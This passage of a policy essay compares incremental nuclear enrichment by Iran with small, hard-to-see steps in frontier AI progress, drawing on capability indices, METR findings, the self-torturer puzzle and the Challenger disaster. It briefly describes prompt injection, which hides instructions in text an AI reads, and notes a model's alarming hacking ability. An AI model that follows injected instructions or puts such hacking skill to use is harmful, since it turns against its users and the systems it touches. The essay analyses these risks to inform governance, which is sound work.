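| July 2019 | Exceeds the deal's limits on enrichment level and stock | No |
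| January 2021 | Resumes enrichment to 20 per cent | No |
| April 2021 | Starts enriching to 60 per cent | No |
| May 2022 | Has enough 60 per cent uranium for one bomb, if enriched further | No |
| May 2025 | Has enough for nearly ten | Yes, the following month |

Iran's enemies acted in secret during these years. An explosion at Natanz in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut power to the centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. The sabotage seems to have hastened Iran's next step, or at least given Iran an excuse for it.

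Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew fastest shortly before the Israeli and American strikes. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms on 17 May 2025, almost 50 per cent more than in the IAEA's February report. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran was adding about one bomb's worth a month while holding talks with the United States. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. The strikes, which ended on 24 June, destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

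### Why a rival waits, and why it stops waiting

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, offers an explanation for such long delays. In their model, one state can work on a bomb while its rival gets only imperfect information about its progress. An early programme may take many years or never succeed, so the rival has little reason to start a war straight away. It becomes willing to attack when it believes the bomb is close.

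A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose that an attack would end the programme at a cost to the rival of 10, and that a finished bomb would cost it 30. Each year there is a one in five chance that a deal or a technical failure ends the programme anyway, and a chance h that the bomb arrives. If neither happens, the rival attacks at the end of the year. Waiting then costs it, on average,

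30h + 10(0.8 − h) = 8 + 20h.

The rival loses 10 by attacking now, so it does better to wait while h is below 10 per cent. If the programme's air defences collapse and the rival would lose only 5 by attacking, the same calculation gives a limit of 4 per cent. A programme with a 6 per cent chance of success this year then becomes a target without having taken a single step. If an attack would only delay the programme, as is more likely in practice, the rival has more reason to wait.

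The danger of attacking also helps to explain how North Korea was able to reach the bomb in stages. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor complex in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Israel faced much less danger when it bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither reactor had started up yet. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so the next step would have closed off the option of attacking, which gave Israel a reason to act early.

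In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show that the threat of attack deters a state from building a weapon if its rival would be certain to see the decision to build, and if the weapon would shift power enough to justify a war to prevent it. When the rival knows that the state might build the weapon in secret and present it as a fait accompli, it may attack on ambiguous evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that was not building one. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

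This model partly explains Iran's behaviour between 2021 and 2025. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent but went no higher for four years, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. Inspectors were most likely to notice the last steps towards a weapon, and Iran's enemies were most likely to punish them. The threat of attack may therefore have deterred those steps but done little to deter the earlier ones. But in June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and the IAEA permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, so nobody could rule out a secret plant after that.

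### What triggered the attack in 2025?

Iran did take a new step just before the attack. On 12 June it told the IAEA that it meant to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and to put better centrifuges into its underground plant at Fordow. On the same day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next morning, but preparations for an operation of that size must have begun before Iran's announcement. Netanyahu said he had ordered it in November 2024 and had first planned it for April.

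He also justified the attack by saying that Iran had accumulated enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, and he accused it of recent secret work on a weapon. The stockpile gave Israel a motive but doesn't explain the date, because Iran had passed one bomb's worth three years earlier and nine is not a special threshold.

Opportunity explains the date better. In the autumn of 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group whose rockets were supposed to deter an attack on Iran, and in October it destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Netanyahu's order came within weeks. Most likely, years of accumulation made Israel want to attack, and it did so when attacking became easier and less risky. But leaders choose their public reasons with care, and evidence of the Israeli government's private deliberations could change this explanation.

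Iran's case differs from the example with ten equal steps, where the rival had less and less reason to resist. Nearly all of the gain in power from a nuclear weapons programme comes at the end, when the country gets a bomb. Each earlier step brings the rival's loss closer, but an attack could still prevent almost all of it, so the rival has more reason to attack as the programme advances. A rival that tolerated the first nine steps may still attack at the tenth, or whenever it can do so with little risk or effort.

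### After the strikes

The attack stopped Iran's known enrichment, at least for a time. Iranian officials have said the country is no longer enriching uranium because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the attack also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the strikes began, and it has been unable to check the figure since. Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant that same day. They have never seen it and don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

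In November 2025, IAEA inspectors were back at many of the sites that the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. PBS reported that in February 2026 the agency still could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their officials gave several reasons, including Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its killing of protesters in January, so this second war is weak evidence about what a nuclear step can provoke. It does show that the first attack hadn't settled the matter. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) found no meaningful progress towards peace. The security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran would not give up "a single atom"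 of its enriched uranium.

Iran now argues that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Both sides have some reason for their position, since inspections could help an attacker choose targets, but without them a potential attacker fears the worst. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this is dangerous even if Iran is doing nothing with the uranium.

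### How AI differs from enrichment

Netanyahu could draw his line on a diagram because enrichment is measured in units both sides accept, and physics determines roughly where the danger lies. AI has no agreed unit of this kind. Computing power, test scores and the share of research done by AI systems measure different things, and nobody knows what level of any of them would be dangerous. Even with a good scale, Iran could still install better centrifuges under Netanyahu's line. A limit on the size of training runs could leave a similar gap if developers found ways to get more from the same computing power.

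Before June 2025, inspectors could weigh Iran's declared uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. No international body has a comparable right to enter data centres and examine what runs there, so a state would have to judge a rival's progress from published results, commercial products and espionage. In the Debs and Monteiro model, poor visibility makes a hidden advance more tempting and a mistaken attack more likely.

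Civilian use makes dangerous steps in AI harder to identify and respond to. Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced highly enriched uranium, so its 60 per cent stock stood out. A frontier AI model, by contrast, is usually a commercial product, and a training run that passes the danger point might look much like one that leads to a better office assistant. An attack on the data centres would also cut off services to hospitals, businesses and possibly the attacker's own citizens, which makes a response to any one step harder to justify.

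The rivals are different too. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the strikes, whereas the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have them. Each is also developing the technology it might want to stop the other from obtaining. Bas and Coe studied such a race in an earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). They found that when neither side yet has a new military technology, war is more likely if one side is expected to get it first and both fear that a war will follow once somebody has it. Under those conditions, a state falling behind might attack over a step it would have ignored in an even race.

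## How large and how visible are the steps in frontier AI?

It is often hard to tell where one step in AI ends and the next begins, partly because of how developers build their systems. They train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

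A developer can take a step in several ways. It can pretrain and release a new model, or put an existing model through more reinforcement learning and release the result as an update. It can also build better tools around an unchanged model, such as software that lets the model run programs or divide a job among copies of itself. Or it can hand more of its own research to the models it already has, in which case the public may see nothing new.

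Product names are a poor guide to what changed between models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace, the industry's best models take about a year and a half to gain 22 points. Anyone who tracked only large pretraining runs would have missed one of the biggest steps of the period.

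Each step may also bring the next one sooner. A better model makes the tools around it more useful, and together they let a laboratory delegate more of its research to AI.

### The average step

The most useful common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Few models have results on every test, so Epoch AI uses models with results on several tests to estimate how hard each test is, and gives every model a single score. The scores allow comparisons even between models that have no tests in common.

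The index's scale is arbitrary, as the website Globaia explains. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. That is about 1.2 points a month. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and together they raised the best score from 136.6 to 162.5. The average record was therefore about 2.2 points above the last one, and a new one arrived every seven or eight weeks. These are the most recent of the thirteen:

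| Model | Released | Score | 90 per cent range | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
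| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

Each model's range overlaps that of the previous record-holder, so on the day of a release these scores alone often couldn't establish that the new model was better. After eight months the difference was clear. The parent in Schelling's example had much the same problem, because each step the child took into the water was small.

The size of a step also depends on how often developers release models. If a company releases models twice as often but progresses at the same rate, each step is half as large.

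Even a broad index sometimes rises in large steps. The largest gain in Epoch AI's series of thirteen records came from OpenAI's o1, which added six points in December 2024, three months after the previous record. At the average pace, a gain of that size takes about five months. The ranges for o1 and the previous record holder don't overlap, so this step was visible immediately.

### Sudden gains in one skill

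A single dangerous skill can improve much more abruptly than the index. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, though it released a model of the same class to the public two months later. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws (turning known weaknesses into working attacks). It was unclear how much the model had improved at finding new flaws, because spending on the search had also risen.

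The public model of that class was Claude Fable 5, in the last row of the table. It beat the previous record by less than a point and sat almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, which makes the class look slightly closer to the trend. Even so, someone who followed only the ECI would have seen nothing unusual in a class of models whose hacking ability had alarmed their developer.

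The British government's AI Security Institute saw both patterns in Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulations of multi-stage attacks.

Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. Suppose an attack needs 20 actions in a row and a single failure ruins it. An AI system that succeeds at each action 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its attacks. At 90 per cent it completes 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. Real attackers can often try again, so the true increase is probably less steep. But steady improvement at individual actions can still look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete whole attacks.

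Averaging scores across tests hides the change further. If a model's score on one of 40 tests rises from 10 to 80 per cent and the other 39 scores stay the same, the plain average rises by less than two percentage points.

Something similar seems to have happened with programming in November 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that tipped "across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became manageable. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, the same as GPT-5 had three months earlier. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits the pattern that a model can be exactly on trend and still cross a threshold. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged Mythos in roughly the same way in *Claude Mythos #3*. He saw no break in the trend after accounting for the model's size and the time elapsed,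 but thought its hacking ability had become frightening.

### A jump in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

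*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. It covers the loss of 13 OpenAI models on unseen code from the company's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Before the break, pretraining hardly improved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, the two models' ECI scores rose from 126 to 153. OpenAI must have found most of that gain elsewhere, chiefly in reinforcement learning and reasoning, and pretraining started to improve again only afterwards. The fairly smooth rise in the index therefore hid a change in what was driving it.

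Any one measure of AI progress can miss part of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Netanyahu's red line similarly left out Iran's centrifuges.

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much to read into the February break. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) accepts the jump but attributes it to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If gw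 is right, the steep fall comes from delayed progress arriving together, and it should flatten out. This explanation is plausible and matters a good deal for forecasts, but it doesn't change the size of the step that a rival faced in 2026.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The share of AI research that AI systems already do is the most important quantity for an intelligence recursion. Nobody has measured it directly, and the available proxies differ widely.

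Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Research did not necessarily speed up as much, because writing code is only part of the work, and a laboratory that can produce code more easily can test many more ideas without having good ideas any more often. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from standard economic assumptions that the figure implies individual researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

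The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR staff guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

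The claim that AI caused the speedup is the weakest part of the argument. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when its AI agents weren't good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's single doubling, in late 2025, might therefore be the same gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026. The published scores can't settle it, and METR relied on evidence it wasn't allowed to publish.

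None of these numbers has a natural break. Anthropic has set its own threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Nothing in particular changes at a laboratory between 1.97 and 2. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so.

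Full automation of research would be a sharper boundary, but much of the danger could arrive before it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially while people were still doing part of it. Whether automated research can serve as a red line also depends partly on who could see a laboratory approaching it.

### What outsiders can see

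Outsiders can test a company's models once they are released, but not the models it is using internally. This can make steady acceleration look like a single large step. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, although one could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

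The size of the unreleased models' lead is uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by another forum user, compares two of the unreleased models on METR's graph with public models of the same date and finds gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Those two may be other versions of the public models, so they are weak evidence of how large the largest gap is. OpenAI's perplexity record includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had released.

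The use of AI inside a laboratory is even harder to observe. METR had better access than any foreign government could expect to get openly, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of its report that a more than twofold speed-up was plausible, but readers of the public version couldn't have known this.

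Pachocki and Kaplan gave outsiders a limited view of their progress by publishing their loss curves, which put their companies at some disadvantage because competitors can read them too. But they chose what to publish and when.

### Slices and surprises

Public releases most closely resemble the thin slices in salami tactics. They are frequent and visible to anyone, and each is so small that its gain may fall within the margin of error. A state that wanted to object would struggle to say which release had gone too far. Most updates and tool improvements are similar, although o3 shows that an advance made after pretraining can be large.

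Laboratories also hand research over to AI in small steps, but a rival doesn't see most of them, so it can't assess each one as it happens. It may learn how much has been handed over only when a much better model appears. The laboratory's series of slices may then look to the rival more like a single fait accompli.

A big advance in pretraining could be a fait accompli. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw, so a company could start and finish one while its rivals were still studying its last release. The Soviet Union similarly hoped to finish installing its missiles in Cuba before the United States discovered them. Secrecy is easier for an AI laboratory, because a spy plane can photograph a data centre but not the model inside.

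A developer may discover an unexpected skill in a model only after training, and by the time a rival hears of it, it is too late to prevent. Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. Its lead in one kind of hacking was equal to about seven months of ordinary progress. That is far from a decisive advantage, but the general index would not have given warning of a larger lead.

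## Are developers using a tactic, or drifting?

A long series of small steps isn't always salami tactics. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass calls them "a policy (not an outcome)", so it matters why someone takes the steps and why each is small. A state that seizes one island at a time to avoid a war is using a tactic. A company that releases a slightly better model every two months may just be selling the best product it has.

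Frontier AI meets only some of Maass's four conditions, and which ones depends on who the two sides are.

| Condition | The United States and China | A company and its competitors | A company and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry | Yes | Yes | No, since much of the public are customers |
| Fait accompli | Partly | Hardly, since a release is ordinary competition | Yes |
| Steps limited to avoid retaliation | Small steps, but mostly for technical and commercial reasons | No, since each company wants a large lead | Small steps, but the motive is unclear |
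| Prospect of repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China come closest to the rivals Maass had in mind, because each worries about the other's relative gains. But his model starts from a status quo that both sides understand, such as a border, and AI has no such status quo. Each government expects the other country's companies to keep improving their AI models, so a new one hardly changes the situation. When an American company trains a better model, China keeps its own models but loses relative position, which it can try to regain by training a better model itself.

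The comparison with salami tactics is even weaker for what happens between companies. A state using these tactics tries to make each step look small, whereas a company launching a model wants its customers and investors to think the step is huge.

The clearest faits accomplis occur in companies' dealings with the public. A company trains and releases a model without asking the people who would suffer if something went wrong. Once businesses depend on the model, a government can't have it withdrawn without disrupting them. Unlike in salami tactics, though, the company doesn't gain what the public loses. People get a useful product, and the company's own staff would be in as much danger as anyone else if the company lost control of a system. Weakening safety promises is closer to salami tactics, because a company can do it one clause at a time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges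 even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened important promises.

### What would count as evidence of intent?

A developer could be using salami tactics without a master plan. The overthrow of Ukraine's president in 2014 seems to have surprised Vladimir Putin, who then improvised the annexation of Crimea. Maass still counts the annexation as a case of salami tactics. A developer would only have to hope for further gains and keep its steps small so that nobody would stop it.

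Maass could show this for Florida because the American government's instructions survive. Madison told his agents to start their revolts in West Florida and then move on to East Florida. His public statements, which blamed private citizens, would have misled anyone who relied on them. Putin likewise denied that the soldiers in Crimea were Russian and admitted only afterwards that they were.

The equivalent for AI might be an internal document advising a company to split a large advance into releases too small to interest regulators, or a government memo that sets a project's pace by what a rival will tolerate. Release schedules can't reveal such a plan, because a company without one would probably release its models in much the same way.

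Companies' disclosures are ambiguous too. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves that make their progress easier to follow, which a company hoping to escape notice would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic's public report in August was less frank than the private version about how much AI had sped up its research. The company may have wanted to avoid a public reaction, or to keep information from competitors. Some developers also say they deliberately release models in small steps, but that their aim is to give society time to respond and adapt.

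### The self-torturer

A person can reach a terrible outcome through small steps without an opponent. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he can gain $10,000 with no noticeable increase in pain. If he turns it up every week, after 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

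His preferences run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. He has the willpower to stop, and he isn't ignorant of what the higher settings are like, because at the start of each week he may try any setting before the dial returns to where it was.

*What's a rational self-torturer to do?* (Portmore, 2018) shows how this leads to a contradiction. The man ought to advance to setting 1, because he could stop there with more money and no more discomfort. But the same reasoning applies at setting 1 and at every setting after that. If he always follows it, taking the first step will lead him to setting 1,000, so he ought not to take it. A laboratory has a similar problem if it defends a new model as only slightly more capable than the last one, because it can say the same of every later model.

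Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn is wrong to treat neighbouring settings as the same. Suppose the man tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7 per cent of occasions and the next on 4 per cent. He can't feel the difference in any single comparison, but his records show it. He should therefore expect a little more pain at the next setting, and stop when the money no longer makes up for it. Similarly, a gain in AI capability scores that is uncertain at one release becomes clear after several.

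Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that better records solve the problem. In their example, every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The thousandth cigarette is as risky as the first, so there is no point at which smoking another stops being worth the risk. Standard decision theory seems to imply that a smoker with stable preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none, yet it seems perfectly sensible to smoke a few and then quit.

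"Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" suggests that many goals are "vague projects", such as writing a book. One lazy afternoon won't prevent anyone from finishing a book, but a writer who takes every afternoon off will never finish. Rationality therefore applies to the whole pattern of choices, which can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The self-torturer must stop at an acceptable setting, but no particular setting is the correct one.

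Quinn advised choosing a stopping point in advance and sticking to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too strict. If the man planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, he has more money and feels no worse, so it's hard to say what he did wrong.

They are probably right about the self-torturer, who can find out what setting 26 feels like and knows that he can stop there. But an AI developer can't reach the danger point and then go back, so it has a much stronger reason to set a limit early and leave a wide margin.

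Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier step and has no reason to expect another. He seems rational even if he ends up in agony. A regulator that compares each new model only with the previous one acts as if it had the same amnesia, even though it can remember the earlier models and has reason to expect more.

*Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* extends the argument to groups. Even a unified group, whose members have no conflict with one another, can ruin its environment through steps that are each negligible. Merging every AI company into a single world project would therefore end the race between them, but the project could still drift toward dangerous AI.

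### How small risks add up

Suppose that each step in AI has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the danger point. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. Each step then has a 0.998 chance of being safe, and the chance that 100 steps in a row are safe is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The chance of passing the danger point within 100 steps is therefore about 18 per cent. Within 347 steps, it is just over 50 per cent.

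A defender of standard decision theory could answer that the benefits add up too. If one step is worth a 0.2 per cent risk, perhaps 100 steps are worth an 18 per cent risk. That may be so, but a laboratory that approves one model at a time never has to defend the 18 per cent risk.

The figure of 18 per cent also assumes that the risk stays the same, that the steps are independent and that developers take all 100 whatever happens. Changing what happens to the risk makes a large difference:

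| What happens to the risk | Chance of passing the danger point in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| It stays at 0.2 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Warnings let developers avoid half of it at every step | 10 per cent |
| It shrinks by a twentieth after each step, as developers learn | 4 per cent |
| It grows by a fiftieth after each step, as systems become more powerful | 47 per cent |

A safe step might be slight evidence that the next one is safe, although treating the steps as independent assumes that it isn't. Suppose there is an even chance that all the steps are harmless or that each one carries a risk of 0.4 per cent. The first step still has a 0.2 per cent risk, and the total for 100 steps is about 17 per cent. After 100 safe steps, the chance that the steps are dangerous has fallen only from 50 to 40 per cent. When the risk per step is small, even a long safe record is weak evidence that the risk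 is zero.

Safe steps can be a reason for more concern. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie at any of the next 500 steps. The first step then has a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching it. After 100 safe steps, it must lie at one of the remaining 400, so the chance at the next step is 0.25 per cent. Developers lower the risk by learning what could go wrong and fixing it, which a run of safe steps doesn't do by itself.

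### Challenger

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, failed. Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight that the gas sometimes eroded the seals.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's standards had gradually become less strict. On one earlier flight the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign of trouble rather than evidence of safety. The rules for the main engines had also loosened. Civil aviation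 rules treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The flight record could hardly show which estimate was right, because even at the engineers' estimate there was a 79 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely.

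In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan said she had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". The records instead showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Vaughan called the problem "normalization of deviance", and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment".

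After each flight, engineers inspected the seals, made repairs and decided whether the risk was acceptable. They compared new damage with what they had accepted last time, much as the parent at the river compared each position with the one before. If the next flight came back with less damage, the repair seemed to have worked. When damage became frequent, it began to seem normal for the machine.

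Vaughan's *System Effects* also explains why nobody higher up stopped this. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. In the hours before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff. The engineers didn't have enough data to prove that the cold made the flight unsafe, and by then NASA expected proof of danger before it would stop.

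NASA changed many of its rules after the accident, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia in much the same way. This time pieces of insulating foam had been striking the shuttle for years, and engineers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Some of NASA's safety offices still got their money from the activities they were meant to oversee.

Vaughan's two main cases are both disasters, so we can't infer from them how often tolerating a fault ends badly. Every shuttle mission had anomalies, and most of them hurt no one. She also points out that researchers know less about organisations that began tolerating faults and then stopped.

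*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the same thing is happening in AI. When companies release a generation of systems without a catastrophe, it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, and people take the lack of a catastrophe as proof that the safety tests work. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Willison wonders whether anybody will care about the vulnerability to these attacks until it causes serious and well-publicised harm.

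AI developers may find such drift harder to notice than NASA did. NASA's engineers could at least check the seals against a design that permitted no erosion. Developers don't specify most of a large language model's behaviour in that much detail, so it is often unclear whether strange behaviour is a fault.

### Competition

A company may see the danger and still keep going because its competitors will. Suppose five companies take 20 steps each, and each step has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the danger point. Together they create a risk of 18 per cent. If one company stops, it gives up its whole frontier business and lowers the total risk by about three percentage points, or less if its competitors speed up to win its customers. Each of the five can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little.

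Each company's step also gives the others a reason to take their own. One company rushes out a model because a competitor is about to release a better one, and the competitor is rushing for the same reason. This excuse is weakest for the leading company, which has nobody to catch up with and can only point to what others might do next.

Competition makes normalization of deviance worse, because a safety test that could delay a release threatens the company's position. But competing companies, unlike the self-torturer in Quinn's puzzle, have others to make an agreement with. They might all prefer a slower pace if they could rely on one another to keep to it, so an enforceable agreement could give each of them what it wants.

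### Threats and rules

A threat can deter someone who is using a tactic because they are weighing the gains from the next step against the likely response. Drift is harder to deter because developers decide only to release the next model, without ever deciding to go to the danger point. NASA already stood to lose its own astronauts if a launch went wrong. The managers in charge went ahead with Challenger because they didn't believe this launch would fail, so threatening them with a worse penalty would probably have changed little.

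A drifting organisation needs rules for itself. It can set a limit well before reaching it, compare every new system with a fixed standard instead of with the last system, and give the final decision to reviewers who have their own funding and information. Such rules can drift too, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) already describes the companies' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth". Where competition causes the drift, the rules also have to bind competitors. Penalties can still help if they apply to each step. For example, if releasing a model without a required test led to a fine, the people approving the release would have to take that into account.

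Mistaking drift for a tactic is also dangerous. Maass notes that rivals tend to attribute each other's unwelcome actions to hostile intent when outside pressures may be the real cause. Officials in Beijing could interpret a series of releases by American companies as a government plan when the companies were mainly trying to win customers and keep up with each other, and officials in Washington could make the same mistake about China. If either government responded by naming a step that would trigger an attack, it might turn drift into a tactic by giving the other side a reason to divide that step into smaller ones.

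## Would small steps defeat a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, a deterrence regime in which states would sabotage any rival AI project that had gone too far. Critics doubt that a rival advancing in small steps would ever give those states a clear reason to act.

### No equivalent of a missile launch

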